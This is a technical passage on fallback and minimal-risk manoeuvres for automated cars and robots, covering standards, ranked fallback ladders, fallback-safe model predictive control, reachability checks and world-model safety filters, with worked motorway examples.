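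A stricter rule lets the agent move down the ranking but never back up. This also prevents switching back and forth, but a camera dazzled for a fifth of a second could then commit the car to stopping in its lane. To avoid this, engineers can require a fault to last for, say, 0.3 s before it rules out a fallback. The car travels 7.5 m in that time, and it is sensible for it to continue its last manoeuvre while it waits.

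### What the standards rank and what they leave open

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith proposed ranking the places where a car might stop. He describes the idea in the article from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society that also splits the term "minimal risk condition" in two. His examples are, in order, stopping in place, in an active lane, on a narrow shoulder, on a wide shoulder, in a car park and in front of a hospital emergency department.

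Such a ranking covers only the end of the manoeuvre. In the notation used earlier, it helps with h, the hazard rate after stopping, but not with G, the risk of reaching the stopping place. The hospital may be the best place for a sick passenger, but driving there may be the wrong choice if the car can barely detect its surroundings.

Smith found that the standard term "minimal risk condition" is ambiguous. Under one reading, a car that can only brake in its lane always reaches its minimal risk condition. He argues that this also blurs SAE's levels of automation, because any system that reliably stops somewhere would count as level 4, and level 3, in which a driver may have to take over, would no longer exist.

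He would expect every car to stop outside the active lanes unless the road, or a part of the vehicle other than its driving system, prevents it. Under that rule, a manufacturer could not justify having only one fallback by building a car that can't perform any others.

*Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), from an industry group called the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, sets out a rough order of fallbacks. The car finishes its trip if its backup systems allow, perhaps at lower speed. If it cannot, it leaves the lane and parks, and if that is impossible too, it makes a controlled stop in its path. Some problems require the controlled stop immediately, including a broken axle, a flooded road and a large-scale conflict between redundant sensors.

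The consortium asked standards writers for criteria on when a car that has tried and failed to park should give up and stop. In its example, a car running on backup power in stop-and-go traffic may use up that power before it reaches the side of the road, so it has to abandon the attempt while it still has enough for a controlled stop.

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) distinguishes the straight stop (type 1), the in-lane stop (type 2) and the shoulder stop (type 3). It also includes a clause on changing from one type to another during the manoeuvre. Types 1 and 2 are the simplest, so the numbers are not an order of preference.

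Under the selection principle, the car should choose the type of manoeuvre that best reduces risk, given its own state and the traffic. It should stop in the safest achievable way, even if that is not the quickest, and it may break a traffic rule to do so, for example by stopping in a lane. A maker could follow this principle by using a ranked list of manoeuvres or by calculating the best one each time. ISO does not cover the decision to start the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes.

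Once the manoeuvre has started, the driving system cannot return to normal operation by itself. Collision avoidance runs independently alongside the manoeuvre, so a car on its way to the shoulder should still brake for a person in front of it. If the driving system is completely incapacitated, a separate vehicle function brings the car to a controlled stop. ISO registered the later part of the series, which covers the shoulder stop, as a project in August 2024.

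The UN's new rules on automated driving do not set an order either. GlobalAutoRegs lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and global technical regulation No. 26, and records a first workshop in October 2026 on applying them. The two sets of rules are identical but belong to separate international agreements. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that more than half of the 62 parties to the older agreement voted on the rules and approved them unanimously. A UN official expected them to enter into force in January 2027, when the period for objections ends.

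According to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules determine when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under the guidance, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on monitoring cars in service and on the maker's safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe.

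A maker can therefore choose its own order but has to defend it, and monitoring may not provide much evidence for doing so. In its comment on the draft, SAE pointed out that makers would not have to report conflicts with other road users during a fallback that ended in the required condition. An engineer would need data on those near misses to compare the risk of reaching the shoulder with that of stopping in the lane.

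### A ladder that starts with the stop

Zhong and colleagues make stopping the first fallback, whereas the rankings for cars put it last. Their design is intended for many kinds of robot, including ones that reach into shelves or open electrical cabinets.

Their robot generates up to 16 candidate actions, and a learned world model predicts how far each would advance the task and how likely it is to cause a collision. A "shield" of eight fixed checks then rejects any action that would break a limit such as joint range, balance or stopping distance. The world model can change the ranking of the remaining actions but cannot bring back a rejected one. If no action is left, the robot works through a ladder:

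1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
2. Reverse a short way to the most recent state in which at least one action passed the checks.
3. Plan again, with more candidate actions and a shorter planning horizon.
4. Request remote control by a human.

Starting with the stop is reasonable because the design assumes certified braking is always available. Engineers verify offline that the robot can brake from every state in which it may operate. At runtime, the shield rejects any action that would leave the robot without enough room to stop. This works only if the shield's model of the robot is conservative and the space the sensors report as free really is free.

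Zhong and colleagues also assume that standing still does no harm, describing a controller that always stops as "safe and useless". This is fair for an arm beside a shelf, which loses only time by holding still. The stop must be a pause at the start of the recovery, because the robot tries the next rung only if the last one fails. If halting counted as success, a stop that always worked would keep the robot from ever reaching the other three rungs.

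On a motorway, every minute of a pause adds risk, and a vehicle cannot safely reverse to an earlier position. Stopping may also be the wrong first choice for a walking robot. Halfway up a staircase, it may have no pose in which it can freeze, and engineers would then have to certify another way of stopping or keep it off stairs.

The researchers tested the design on LIBERO-Long, a simulated benchmark with ten robot tasks, using 600 attempts for each version.

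| Version | Success | Collision | Stuck | Used a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| World-model ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| Shield and ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

The shield prevented most of the collisions, but the robot got stuck more often. Adding the world model's ranking brought the stuck rate back down and made fallbacks less frequent. The combination's success rate was seven points higher than the shield's alone, a gain that is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.014). It was also three points higher than with ranking alone, but the researchers acknowledge that this gain could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.29). The world model cannot overrule the shield, which is important because its collision predictor missed 14% of collisions in a separate test.

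These results provide little evidence about the ladder itself. Zhong and colleagues argue that developers should report how often a robot reaches each rung, but they report only the overall fallback rate. They did not test another order, such as planning again before reversing, or run the design on a real robot. The full version also collided in 3% of attempts, even though it was supposed to be able to brake at all times. That guarantee covers only hazards that the shield's model includes.

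### A ladder for the motorway car

The information table and the earlier risk figures are enough to rank the motorway car's fallbacks. The expected wait is the control centre's estimate of the average time until help arrives. If the car receives no estimate, it should assume a long wait, because a broken link to the centre also prevents it from calling for help.

| Rung | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
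| 1 | Continue slowly to the exit | Forward view reliable for 30 m, expected wait over 45 minutes |
| 2 | Move to the shoulder | Side and rear perception working and showing a clear shoulder, expected wait over 2.2 minutes |
| 3 | Continue slowly to the exit | Forward view reliable for 30 m, expected wait over 6.5 minutes |
| 4 | In-lane stop | None beyond knowing the lane |
| 5 | Straight stop | None |

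Rungs 1 to 4 require the car to know its position in the lane. When no markings are visible, ISO's definition of a lane boundary allows the car to use crash barriers or its position on a digital map.

The exit appears twice because its rank depends on whether the shoulder is available. Suppose the expected wait is ten minutes. If the car's side sensors are working, it skips rung 1 and moves to the shoulder, at a total risk of 0.003 compared with 0.010 in the lane. If the side sensors aren't working, it uses rung 3 and drives to the exit, at a risk of 0.0065. If it has also lost its forward view, it stops in its lane.

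The car's choice depends on three yes-or-no conditions (forward view, side perception and lane position) and on which of four ranges the expected wait falls into. That makes 32 combinations (2 × 2 × 2 × 4). An engineer can check them all on one sheet of paper, which would be impossible with a planner that weighs continuous probabilities.

The check shows that the ladder gives the worse option when the car knows its lane but has lost both its forward view and its side perception, and help is an hour away. The ladder stops the car in its lane, at a risk of 0.060, while moving to the shoulder blind would carry a risk of 0.026. This happens because the ladder strictly requires side perception for a move to the shoulder, even though the shoulder is empty in 98% of places.

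The designer could add a rung that sends the car to the shoulder without side perception if the expected wait is longer than 22 minutes. This would split one of the waiting ranges in two and raise the number of combinations to 40. A few more exceptions like this would make the ladder as hard to check as the calculation it replaced.

The case for the extra rung also depends on how high the hazard rates are. If both were a tenth as high, which the English motorway figures allow, an hour in the lane would carry a risk of 0.006 and moving blind to the shoulder about 0.021, so the simple ladder would be right. A designer could reasonably refuse to send a car blindly onto a shoulder based on a hazard rate that nobody has measured.

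A fixed order can also make the car take too much risk. Suppose roadworks have left obstacles on the shoulder in 20% of places instead of 2%. The side sensors still miss one obstacle in ten, so the risk of moving over rises from 0.002 to 0.02. For a ten-minute wait, the shoulder's total risk is now 0.021, about twice the lane's. But if the sensors show a clear shoulder, the car still moves over, because every condition of rung 2 is met.

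### When to compute the choice afresh

To avoid the roadworks mistake, the operator can work out the thresholds for each stretch of road from fleet records and store them in the car's map, so the car doesn't have to calculate them in an emergency. The car would use the same ladder, but on the stretch with roadworks, rung 2 would require an expected wait of over 22 minutes instead of 2.2.

Some conditions can change after the trigger, and the car often has a few seconds to respond. Moving to the shoulder and stopping gently in the lane can both start with the same braking, so the car can begin braking before it chooses between them. If it brakes in its lane for 4 s first, it has time for six decisions at the 590 ms each that Zhong and colleagues measured. During that time it can check the shoulder at closer range or read a new estimate of the wait.

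An arbitration graph lets a designer combine both approaches. The car could compare the estimated costs of the shoulder and the exit, with the two stops in fixed order below them. If the calculation failed or took too long, the car could still use the fixed order. Zhong and colleagues' robot has a similar safeguard, since its controller never waits for the world model. When they ran the world model on a nearby computer over a network, 0.4% of decisions missed the 300 ms limit, and the robot continued without a new ranking.

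Thresholds that engineers derived from fleet records are probably more reliable than a risk estimate that the car has just computed from a dirty camera. The car should depart from its ranked fallbacks only if the new information comes from a source that the fault cannot have affected, and if the alternative would still be better under other reasonable values of the uncertain figures.

Moving to the shoulder blind fails this test, because the answer reverses when the hazard rates are a tenth as high. A move prompted by a new waiting time from the control centre can pass it. Suppose the car has working side sensors but no forward view, and the centre raises its estimate from one minute to 60 minutes while the car is still braking. The shoulder now carries a risk of 0.008 and the lane 0.060. With both hazard rates a tenth as high, the shoulder is still safer, at 0.0026 against 0.006. The car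 only has to rerun its ladder with the new waiting time, provided it has not yet committed to stopping in the lane.

After the car has stopped, it usually has time to compare all its options whenever the expected wait changes. But if it may only move down its ladder, it cannot move to the shoulder even when the comparison favours doing so. A designer who wants the mixed plan described earlier, in which the car waits a minute in the lane and then moves to the shoulder, therefore has to define that plan as a single rung.

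## Keeping a fallback available before it is needed

A fallback ladder is useful only if the car can still carry out one of its actions when the trigger comes. Whether it can depends on the car's speed, its lane and how much road it can see. Normal driving has already determined these by then, so the normal plan has to keep a fallback possible.

The motorway car's stopping distance shows how easily the option disappears. The earlier figure of 63 m assumed braking at 5 m/s² with no delay. If the brakes take 0.5 s to respond and then slow the car at 4 m/s², the distance from a speed v is

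d = 0.5v + v²/8

At 25 m/s, the stopping distance is 12.5 + 78.1, or about 91 m. While the car can trust its sensors out to 100 m, it can stop within the road it sees, with 9 m to spare. If spray cuts the trusted range to 60 m, the car must slow to 20 m/s or less to be able to stop in time, since stopping from 20 m/s takes 10 + 50, or 60 m. Stopping from 25 m/s within 60 m would take braking of about 6.6 m/s², which may not be possible on a road wet enough to throw up spray.

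*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, uses the term "inevitable failure set" for the states from which every available action ends in failure. If a monitor detects a fault only after the car has entered this set, no fallback can prevent failure.

*RESCUE* (2026) looked for the last point at which a failing robot could still recover. It took 66 failed attempts by a robot-control model on a benchmark of handling tasks and went back to every saved point in each. If the robot carried on, only 14 failures contained a point that met the study's test for being recoverable. With a scripted recovery, 33 did. In 32 failures, neither response worked from any saved point, so an earlier alarm would not have helped. The script made no overall difference for a second model, which had 25 recoverable failures out of 55 with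 or without it.

Even a good monitor may leave little time to act. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) reports that, under the hardest pushes tested, a walking robot's torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 s after a confident prediction that the robot would fall. The motorway car would travel 14.5 m in that time, more than the 9 m it has to spare.

### Fallback-Safe MPC

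Model predictive control (MPC) plans several seconds ahead, carries out only the first action and then plans again from the new position. Zheng and colleagues trace the idea of giving MPC a "Plan B" to work from 2019 on cars that suddenly lose grip. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) applied the idea to perception failures in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, where the approach described here originated. They objected that earlier designs often assumed a safe fallback would always exist. But a delivery drone that lands whenever its vision fails, for example, may come down on a busy road.

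Their method has five steps:

1. **Set an error bound.** The designers choose how far the estimated state may differ from the true one in normal conditions.
2. **Define a recovery set.** This is a set of states in which the agent can remain safely using only measurements that survive the loss of perception. A drone standing in a field is in such a set, because it needs no obstacle detector.
3. **Make two plans at once.** The normal plan pursues the task. The fallback plan must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, without breaking a safety limit on the way, for every perception error within the bound and every allowed disturbance, such as wind. Both plans start with the same action.
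4. **Monitor the bound.** A monitor turns a score for how unusual the sensor data look into an alarm when the error has probably exceeded the bound.
5. **Switch.** After an alarm, the agent follows the fallback plan it made one step earlier, then stays in the recovery set.

The shared first action makes the switch possible. When the alarm comes, the agent has already carried out the first step of its latest fallback plan, so it can continue with the second step instead of making a new plan from data it no longer trusts.

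A set X_R is a recovery set if f(x, π(g(x)), w) lies in X_R for every state x in X_R and every disturbance w. Here g(x) is the surviving measurement, π is the rule that turns it into an action, and f gives the next state. For the motorway car, no stopped position strictly passes this test if "safe" includes not being hit from behind. A designer has to accept positions with a low enough hazard rate, which would include a clear shoulder and might exclude the live lane.

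### What the method guarantees

Sinha and colleagues prove that the agent always has a valid fallback plan until the alarm, and that it never breaks a safety limit before or after the alarm, no matter how bad perception becomes afterward. The proof assumes that a fallback exists at the start, that the error stays within the bound until the alarm, that disturbances stay within their limits, and that the surviving measurements remain accurate.

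The monitor may miss a fault, so they calibrate it with a form of conformal prediction, using recorded runs in which the true state is known. The probability that the agent stays within its safety limits is then at least

1 − δ − 1/(N + 1) − D

where δ is a risk tolerance that the designers choose and N is the number of recorded runs with a perception fault. D measures how much the faults in use differ from the recorded ones, from 0 if they follow the same distribution to 1 if they have nothing in common. To keep δ + 1/(N + 1) at 5%, designers need at least 20 recorded faults. With fewer, the monitor can meet the target only by raising the alarm every time.

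D is the weak point. It is zero if the designers collect the data in the same mix of conditions and with the same planner. Otherwise, bounding it tightly requires further assumptions. If a kind of fault is missing from the data, D can be so large that no guarantee remains.

The assumption about surviving measurements is also hard to meet, because a common-cause failure can disable the fallback's sensors along with the main ones. If the motorway car's shoulder plan relies on a side camera covered in the same spray, the car has no fallback as the proof defines one. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) asks developers to report which sensors each safeguard depends on.

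Sinha and colleagues tested the method in simulation. In one test, a drone had to cross a road with safe landing ground on both sides. It stayed able to land on the near side, slowed down, and crossed only after finding a fallback path to the far side. A comparison planner that looked for a landing place only after its vision failed crash-landed on the road. In another test, the drone lost its vision while landing and flew away into open space, whereas a planner that assumed reliable perception crashed. These tests support the planning method, but they gave the drone a perfect monitor for perception failures, so they didn't test how well it could detect them.

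In the third test, which included the monitor, a simulated aircraft taxied along a runway using a neural network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings. It then met rain, snow or darkness, and its fallback was to brake to a stop. The researchers calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. With a risk tolerance of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and in over 80% of the runs where it stopped, it would otherwise have done so. False alarms were close to zero even with a tolerance of 5%.

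That is strong evidence that the calibration holds under familiar conditions. But the only position limit in the test was the edge of the runway, so an aircraft stopped on the runway counted as safe. The test couldn't show whether stopping was the best fallback. The method also does not allow a return to normal operation after the alarm.

### Checking the whole plan

Fallback-Safe MPC guarantees a recovery from the next step and then checks again. *SCRAMPPI* (Srirangam, Jung and colleagues, 2026) requires a recovery from every state along the normal plan. It first uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to calculate, for each point on a grid of positions, headings and speeds, whether the robot can reach a recovery target within a set time without entering a forbidden area. While driving, the planner looks up each planned state in this grid and rejects any plan containing a state with no recovery.

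In one of their simulations, which is close to the motorway example, a car drives round a 90° bend with hidden patches of ice. Its recovery target is the shoulder, where the grip is known to be good. They compared four planners on this bend and on a second task, crossing 100 cluttered maps with a limited view.

| Planner | Success on ice (25 runs) | Success on maps (100 runs) | Average time to goal on maps |
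|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery check | 12% | 88% | 16.0 s |
| Two plans sharing the first action | 72% | 84% | 23.1 s |
| Every state, by trial searches | 80% | 97% | 22.4 s |
| Every state, by lookup (SCRAMPPI) | 100% | 100% | 20.4 s |

Both planners that checked every state did better than the one whose two plans shared only a first action. The planners also differ in how they search, so the extra checks may not explain the whole gap. Keeping a recovery open made successful trips on the maps about 28% longer than they were with no check. Srirangam and colleagues also ran 40 trials on a small wheeled robot that had to stay close to hiding places. The robot reached its goal in all 20 undisturbed trials, and in each of the other 20 it reached a hiding place within 1.6 s.

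These results don't transfer directly to a motorway. The simulated car drove at about 4.5 m/s and had 2.6 s to reach the shoulder, while the motorway car needs 10 s to stop there. The grid grows exponentially with the number of quantities describing the vehicle, and the five-quantity ice model already took 9.7 s to compute. The researchers say their short recovery times cannot represent distant or slow recoveries.

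*Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025), on formation flight over cities, builds each candidate plan from a normal path and a backup path. An aircraft follows the normal path until a switch time, then takes the backup path into a set of states where a backup controller can keep it safe indefinitely. A motorway car could do the same with the shoulder as its backup set, looking for the latest switch time at which it can still reach the shoulder.

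### Plans that branch after a shared start

While a fallback plan prepares for one kind of problem, a branching plan prepares for several possible futures, with a separate branch for each. The planner must choose the same actions on every branch until the agent can tell which future it is in. Otherwise the plan would depend on information the agent doesn't yet have.

Suppose the motorway car sees a dark patch 100 m ahead that could be a shadow or a stationary vehicle. One branch of its plan drives on and the other stops. If the car holds 25 m/s, it must decide within about 0.4 s, before it uses up its spare 9 m. If it is already braking gently at 2 m/s², it can wait about 0.85 s. If the patch turns out to be a shadow, the car has lost less than 2 m/s of speed and has had twice as long to look.

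*Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) calculates this kind of deadline as the latest time the car can still reach the space required by every branch. Zheng and colleagues explain that a fixed deadline makes the car drive too cautiously if it is too early and react too slowly if it is too late.

Each branch of the plan must also cover enough time to complete its maneuver. *Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing* (2026) pairs a normal plan with a fallback plan and requires the fallback to end in a safe resting state. At 25 m/s, the fallback must extend at least 6.75 s ahead to stop in the lane and about 10 s to stop on the shoulder.

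Branching can also prepare a car for traffic it cannot see. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) was partly a response to three crashes in which Waymo cars hit a road user hidden by a larger vehicle. The method plans for the most likely future, in which nobody emerges, but keeps a safe response available in case a hidden road user who is obeying the traffic rules does. As the car sees more empty road, fewer places remain where someone could be hidden, so it can drive less cautiously. Nyberg and colleagues argue that the main planner must take its fallback into account from the start, because a separate safety check that steps in later may have to brake hard.

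Their planner controls only speed and assumes the car perfectly perceives everything in direct view, which the motorway car cannot do. Zheng and colleagues find the same division across the field, with researchers mostly using branching for uncertainty about other road users and handling sensor faults by switching after detection. The switching methods often assume that the car notices a fault at once, but real faults can be gradual, like a lens slowly getting dirty.

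A branching plan protects only against the futures it includes, and each added branch requires more computation. Planners therefore drop unlikely branches, which may be the dangerous ones. Zheng and colleagues also describe a planner that keeps several recovery options available while a language model reasons.

### Full braking as a permanent reserve

Taş, Brusius and Stiller (2023), in *Decision-theoretic MPC*, describe a planner that weighs two manoeuvres by how likely each is to be the right one and finds a shared first segment that suits both. Throughout that segment, the car must still be able to brake fully. They call this fixed fallback the "Z-plan", the car's last option.

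The planner does not treat the braking distance as exact. If the speed v and deceleration a have standard errors σ_v and σ_a, the variance of the braking distance is approximately

σ² = (v/a)² σ_v² + (v²/2a²)² σ_a²

The stopping point must then lie within the visible road with a chosen probability. Suppose the motorway car's standard errors are 0.3 m/s and 0.3 m/s², and the designers want 99% confidence. The safety margin is then about 8 m, which lowers the highest speed for a 60 m view from 20 to about 18.5 m/s.

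Planning time also matters, because the car cannot change its current actions while it calculates. If slow planning raised the delay from 0.5 to 1 s, the limit for a 60 m view would be 18.3 m/s even without the margin. Taş and colleagues note that slow replanning and a short view can together keep a car from ever reaching its desired speed.

In one simulation, a car detects an object 15 m ahead that has a 50% chance of being real. A conventional planner brakes as though the object were certainly there. The decision-theoretic planner slows more gently because it takes into account that the car can still brake fully if the object persists. In a test with a real car, the car approached a T-junction where another driver seemed unlikely to give way but braked at the last moment. The test car slowed enough to be able to stop, then accelerated once the other driver had yielded. The other vehicle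 sent its position by radio, so the test did not involve perception errors.

Swerving was considered as the fallback and rejected for two reasons. Simplified models of a car become inaccurate at the limits of its handling, and the car could swerve into something outside its view. Both reasons are sound for a sudden emergency, but not for a gradual move onto a shoulder the car has already checked.

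Braking alone can be a poor fallback on a motorway. The planner's stopping constraints cover only what is ahead or crossing, so the Z-plan can satisfy them even with a lorry close behind. A car could also meet every constraint while driving in the middle lane with a vehicle beside it and no route to the shoulder. It could always brake to a stop, but stopping there would often be the wrong choice for a long wait.

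To keep the shoulder available, the car has to drive in the lane next to it, leave room to move across, and track where the shoulder ends. Requiring an available shoulder at all times would be impractical, because the car could never cross a bridge without one. A designer could instead require that the car always be able to stop in its lane, and that it be able to stop on the shoulder wherever the road has one. Before a 500 m bridge, which takes 25 s to cross at 20 m/s, the car could check that its sensors are working well and pull over first if they are not.

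### The cost of the error bound

Sinha and colleagues point out a trade-off in choosing the error bound. A larger bound makes the agent more cautious in normal operation, because its plans must allow for larger errors. A smaller bound lets it move faster, but ordinary errors exceed the bound more often, triggering the fallback each time.

Suppose the motorway car estimates that it can see 60 m, and its designers subtract the bound from that estimate before setting its speed. The fallback rates below are invented.

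| Error bound | Highest speed | Time for 100 km | Fallbacks per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 19.1 m/s | 87 min | 100 |
| 10 m | 18.1 m/s | 92 min | 10 |
| 20 m | 16.0 m/s | 104 min | 1 |

Raising the bound from 5 to 10 m adds five minutes and prevents 90 fallbacks, while raising it from 10 to 20 m adds another 12 minutes and prevents nine more. The best bound depends on how dangerous each fallback is, so a car that can usually reach a shoulder can use a smaller bound than one that always stops in its lane. Driving more slowly also adds risk when the traffic behind is travelling at 25 m/s.

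A bound that changes with conditions avoids some of this caution. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) sets its safety margin by multiplying a live measure of epistemic uncertainty by the largest ratio of error to uncertainty in its calibration data. The margin is small when the sensor data look familiar and grows when they don't. Simulations with a small racing car and a four-legged robot support the method, but there is no proof that the margin covers the true error. Like prediction error, the uncertainty measure can miss a dirty camera, which would leave the margin too small. Better prediction is a more dependable way to reduce caution. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), on a robot that balances on a ball, notes that a more accurate predictor makes the robot's plans less cautious without changing the guarantee.

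A bound can also become so large that no plan satisfies it. *Horizon-Dependent Tube MPC for Spacecraft Rendezvous on Elliptical Orbits* (2026) tightened a simulated spacecraft's limits to allow for growing errors. This worked in light and medium disturbances, but in extreme ones the planner often found no valid plan and handed over to a simpler controller without the same protection. The spacecraft then broke its limit by 1,960 m in the median trial, compared with 0.5 m for an ordinary planner. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a driving system that checks each path before following it, brakes when no path passes, but the braking does not carry the same assurance as a checked path.

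*Safe-Ballbot* keeps its previous plan when it cannot compute a new one. This would suit the motorway car if its view suddenly fell from 100 m to 60 m, because it had just seen 100 m of clear road. If the car brakes at once, it slows to 20 m/s after about 41 m, and its 60 m view then reaches the end of that stretch. Until then, it can always stop within road it has already seen, provided nothing has moved into its path and it notices the change within 0.4 s.

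## Choosing a fallback with learned world models and vision-language models

The braking limits in the last section come from a short equation that any engineer can check, but nobody has such an equation for a tower of blocks about to topple or an egg sliding off a spatula. So roboticists train neural networks to predict from camera images what will happen next, and use the predictions to decide when to start a fallback and which one to choose. Those predictions may be wrong just when the choice depends on them, so much recent work tries to detect the errors in time.

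Other researchers use vision-language models (general-purpose AI models that accept images as well as text) to choose a fallback based on what a scene means. A planner that uses only shapes and distances would treat a flag warning of divers as a small floating obstacle.

### A safety filter inside a learned world model

The world models in this work use a network called an encoder to compress each set of camera images into a latent state, a long list of numbers that summarises the scene. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the planned action. The individual numbers have no physical labels, so an engineer cannot look up a car's speed in them.

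A safety filter checks every action that the machine's normal controller proposes, using two scores. The margin, l(z), comes from a classifier that researchers train on examples of safe and failed states, and it is negative if the latent state z is a failure. The value, V(z), is the lowest margin the machine will reach from z if it acts as safely as possible from then on:

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a of V(z′) }

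where z′ is the predicted next state after action a. A negative value means the machine will fail whatever it does. Researchers train the value function by trial and error inside the world model's predictions, without risking a real robot. The same training produces a safety policy, a network that picks the action leading to the highest value.

At each step, the filter predicts the state the proposed action would lead to. If the value of that state is above a threshold, the machine takes the action. Otherwise, the filter triggers the fallback, which is whatever the safety policy does.

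On the motorway, a single network would then choose between stopping, moving to the shoulder and continuing, and nobody could explain its choice by pointing to a ranked list of fallbacks. The choice would depend heavily on what the designers had labelled as failure. If the training runs ended as soon as the car stopped, stopping in a live lane would count as safe, and the policy might well learn to brake there every time.

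### Treating disagreement as failure

The filter learns from futures that the world model predicts, so it also learns the model's mistakes. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show this in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* with a simulated car that must avoid two areas. The model's training data contained no examples of the car entering one of them. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that area, it showed the car jumping to a safe position elsewhere in the image. A filter trained on such predictions learns that entering the area is safe.

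Their method, UNISafe, adds an ensemble, a group of networks that each predict the next latent state. It measures how far they disagree:

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

Each prediction is a probability distribution, and H is its entropy, a measure of spread. If every network predicts the same wide spread, the two terms are equal and u is zero, because the uncertainty comes from chance. If each network is confident but they predict different things, u is large, which points to epistemic uncertainty. UNISafe then replaces the margin with

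min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive scaling constant and ε is a threshold. Any step with u above ε now counts as a failure, just like a crash, so the safety policy learns to steer away from unfamiliar situations as well as known hazards.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε by conformal prediction on familiar runs held out of training. In a test where no training run had entered the forbidden area, the filter identified 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold, but only 43% with a threshold 0.3 higher.

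In another simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions. The arm failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the plain filter and 20% with UNISafe, which left another 8% unfinished. A version that did not separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge failed in 18% of runs but left 28% unfinished.

UNISafe suits a machine that can retreat to a familiar state, which the motorway car may not be able to do. If spray makes every forward view unfamiliar, stopping, moving over and continuing all lead to states that UNISafe counts as failures, so the filter has little basis for choosing among them.

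Ensemble disagreement is also only indirect evidence of error. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can predict wrongly even in situations that resemble its training data, and that the ensemble may not reflect the world model's true uncertainty because it is a separate module.

### Measuring the error while the machine runs

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, published in September, use the prediction error itself. Their filter repeats five steps:

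1. The world model predicts the next latent state.
2. When the next images arrive, the encoder infers the latent state from them. The distance between the two states is the prediction error.
3. The filter uses the errors so far to set a radius.
4. It treats every state within that radius of the next prediction as possible, and searches this uncertainty set for the state with the lowest value.
5. If that lowest value is at or below the threshold, the safety policy takes over.

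This is the worst-case rule, applied to a set that grows as the model's predictions get worse. Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.5, the threshold is 0.2, and the value falls by 0.1 for each unit of distance in the worst direction. If the set has a radius of 1, the lowest value is 0.4 and the machine continues. If the radius is 4, the lowest value is 0.1 and the safety policy takes over.

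The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, a version of conformal prediction that corrects itself as data arrive. At step t the radius is large enough to cover a share 1 − α_t of the errors so far. After each step the filter updates

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − miss_t)

where miss_t is 1 if the latest error was larger than the radius and 0 if not. Cao and Bansal set the target α to 0.2 and the step size λ to 0.05. A miss therefore lowers α_t by 0.04 and widens the set, while a hit raises it by 0.01. Starting from 0.2, five misses in a row bring α_t to zero, and the formula then asks for an infinite radius. At 15 steps a second this takes a third of a second, in which the motorway car would travel about 8 m.

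The filter caps the set's radius at a finite value calibrated on earlier runs. Without the cap, it could search latent vectors so far from the prediction that they may not describe any possible scene, and it could find a disastrous outcome for every action. The filter starts at the cap because it has not yet recorded any errors, so it is most cautious at the beginning.

#### The car that went 1.5 times too fast

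For the first test, Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car steering among obstacles. They then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as it had in training.

With UNISafe, the car hit an obstacle. The ensemble's disagreement barely changed when the car entered the zone and stayed below the threshold until the collision. A map of the scores showed no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone. The networks had all learned the old speed, so they all made the same wrong forecast.

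Another filter, ACoFi, adjusts its threshold when the value function differs from its own updated estimate. Both values came from the same wrong model, so the difference stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, and this car crashed too. With the filter that used measured prediction error, the error rose sharply as soon as the car sped up. The uncertainty set grew, and the safety policy steered the car away in time.

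Cao and Bansal designed this case to expose the weakness of the older signals, so it can't be used to estimate how often that weakness matters. It does show that agreement among predictors is not evidence of accuracy when they were trained on the same data.

#### The simulated arm and the thrown tomato

The second test used a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal first tested the world model with only its ordinary imperfections. They then made its time step twice or half as long as the real one, or fed it images that were two or four steps old.

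With the ordinary model, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. After the changes, it had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or LatentSafe, a plain filter with no correction. UNISafe failed even less often, but only because the arm frequently stalled. The arm drifted into states that the ensemble flagged as unfamiliar, so the safety policy repeatedly took over and the arm never got back to its task.

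The new filter also left more tasks unfinished after the changes, but for a different reason. It made the arm back away from the vase in time, but the normal controller then had to resume from a position it had never trained for, and sometimes could not. Cao and Bansal argue that this is the less serious mistake, since a broken vase is permanent and an unfinished task can continue later. That is reasonable for an arm beside a shelf. But a car that stalls on a motorway has in effect chosen to stop there, so its designers would have to count an unfinished trip as a possible source of harm.

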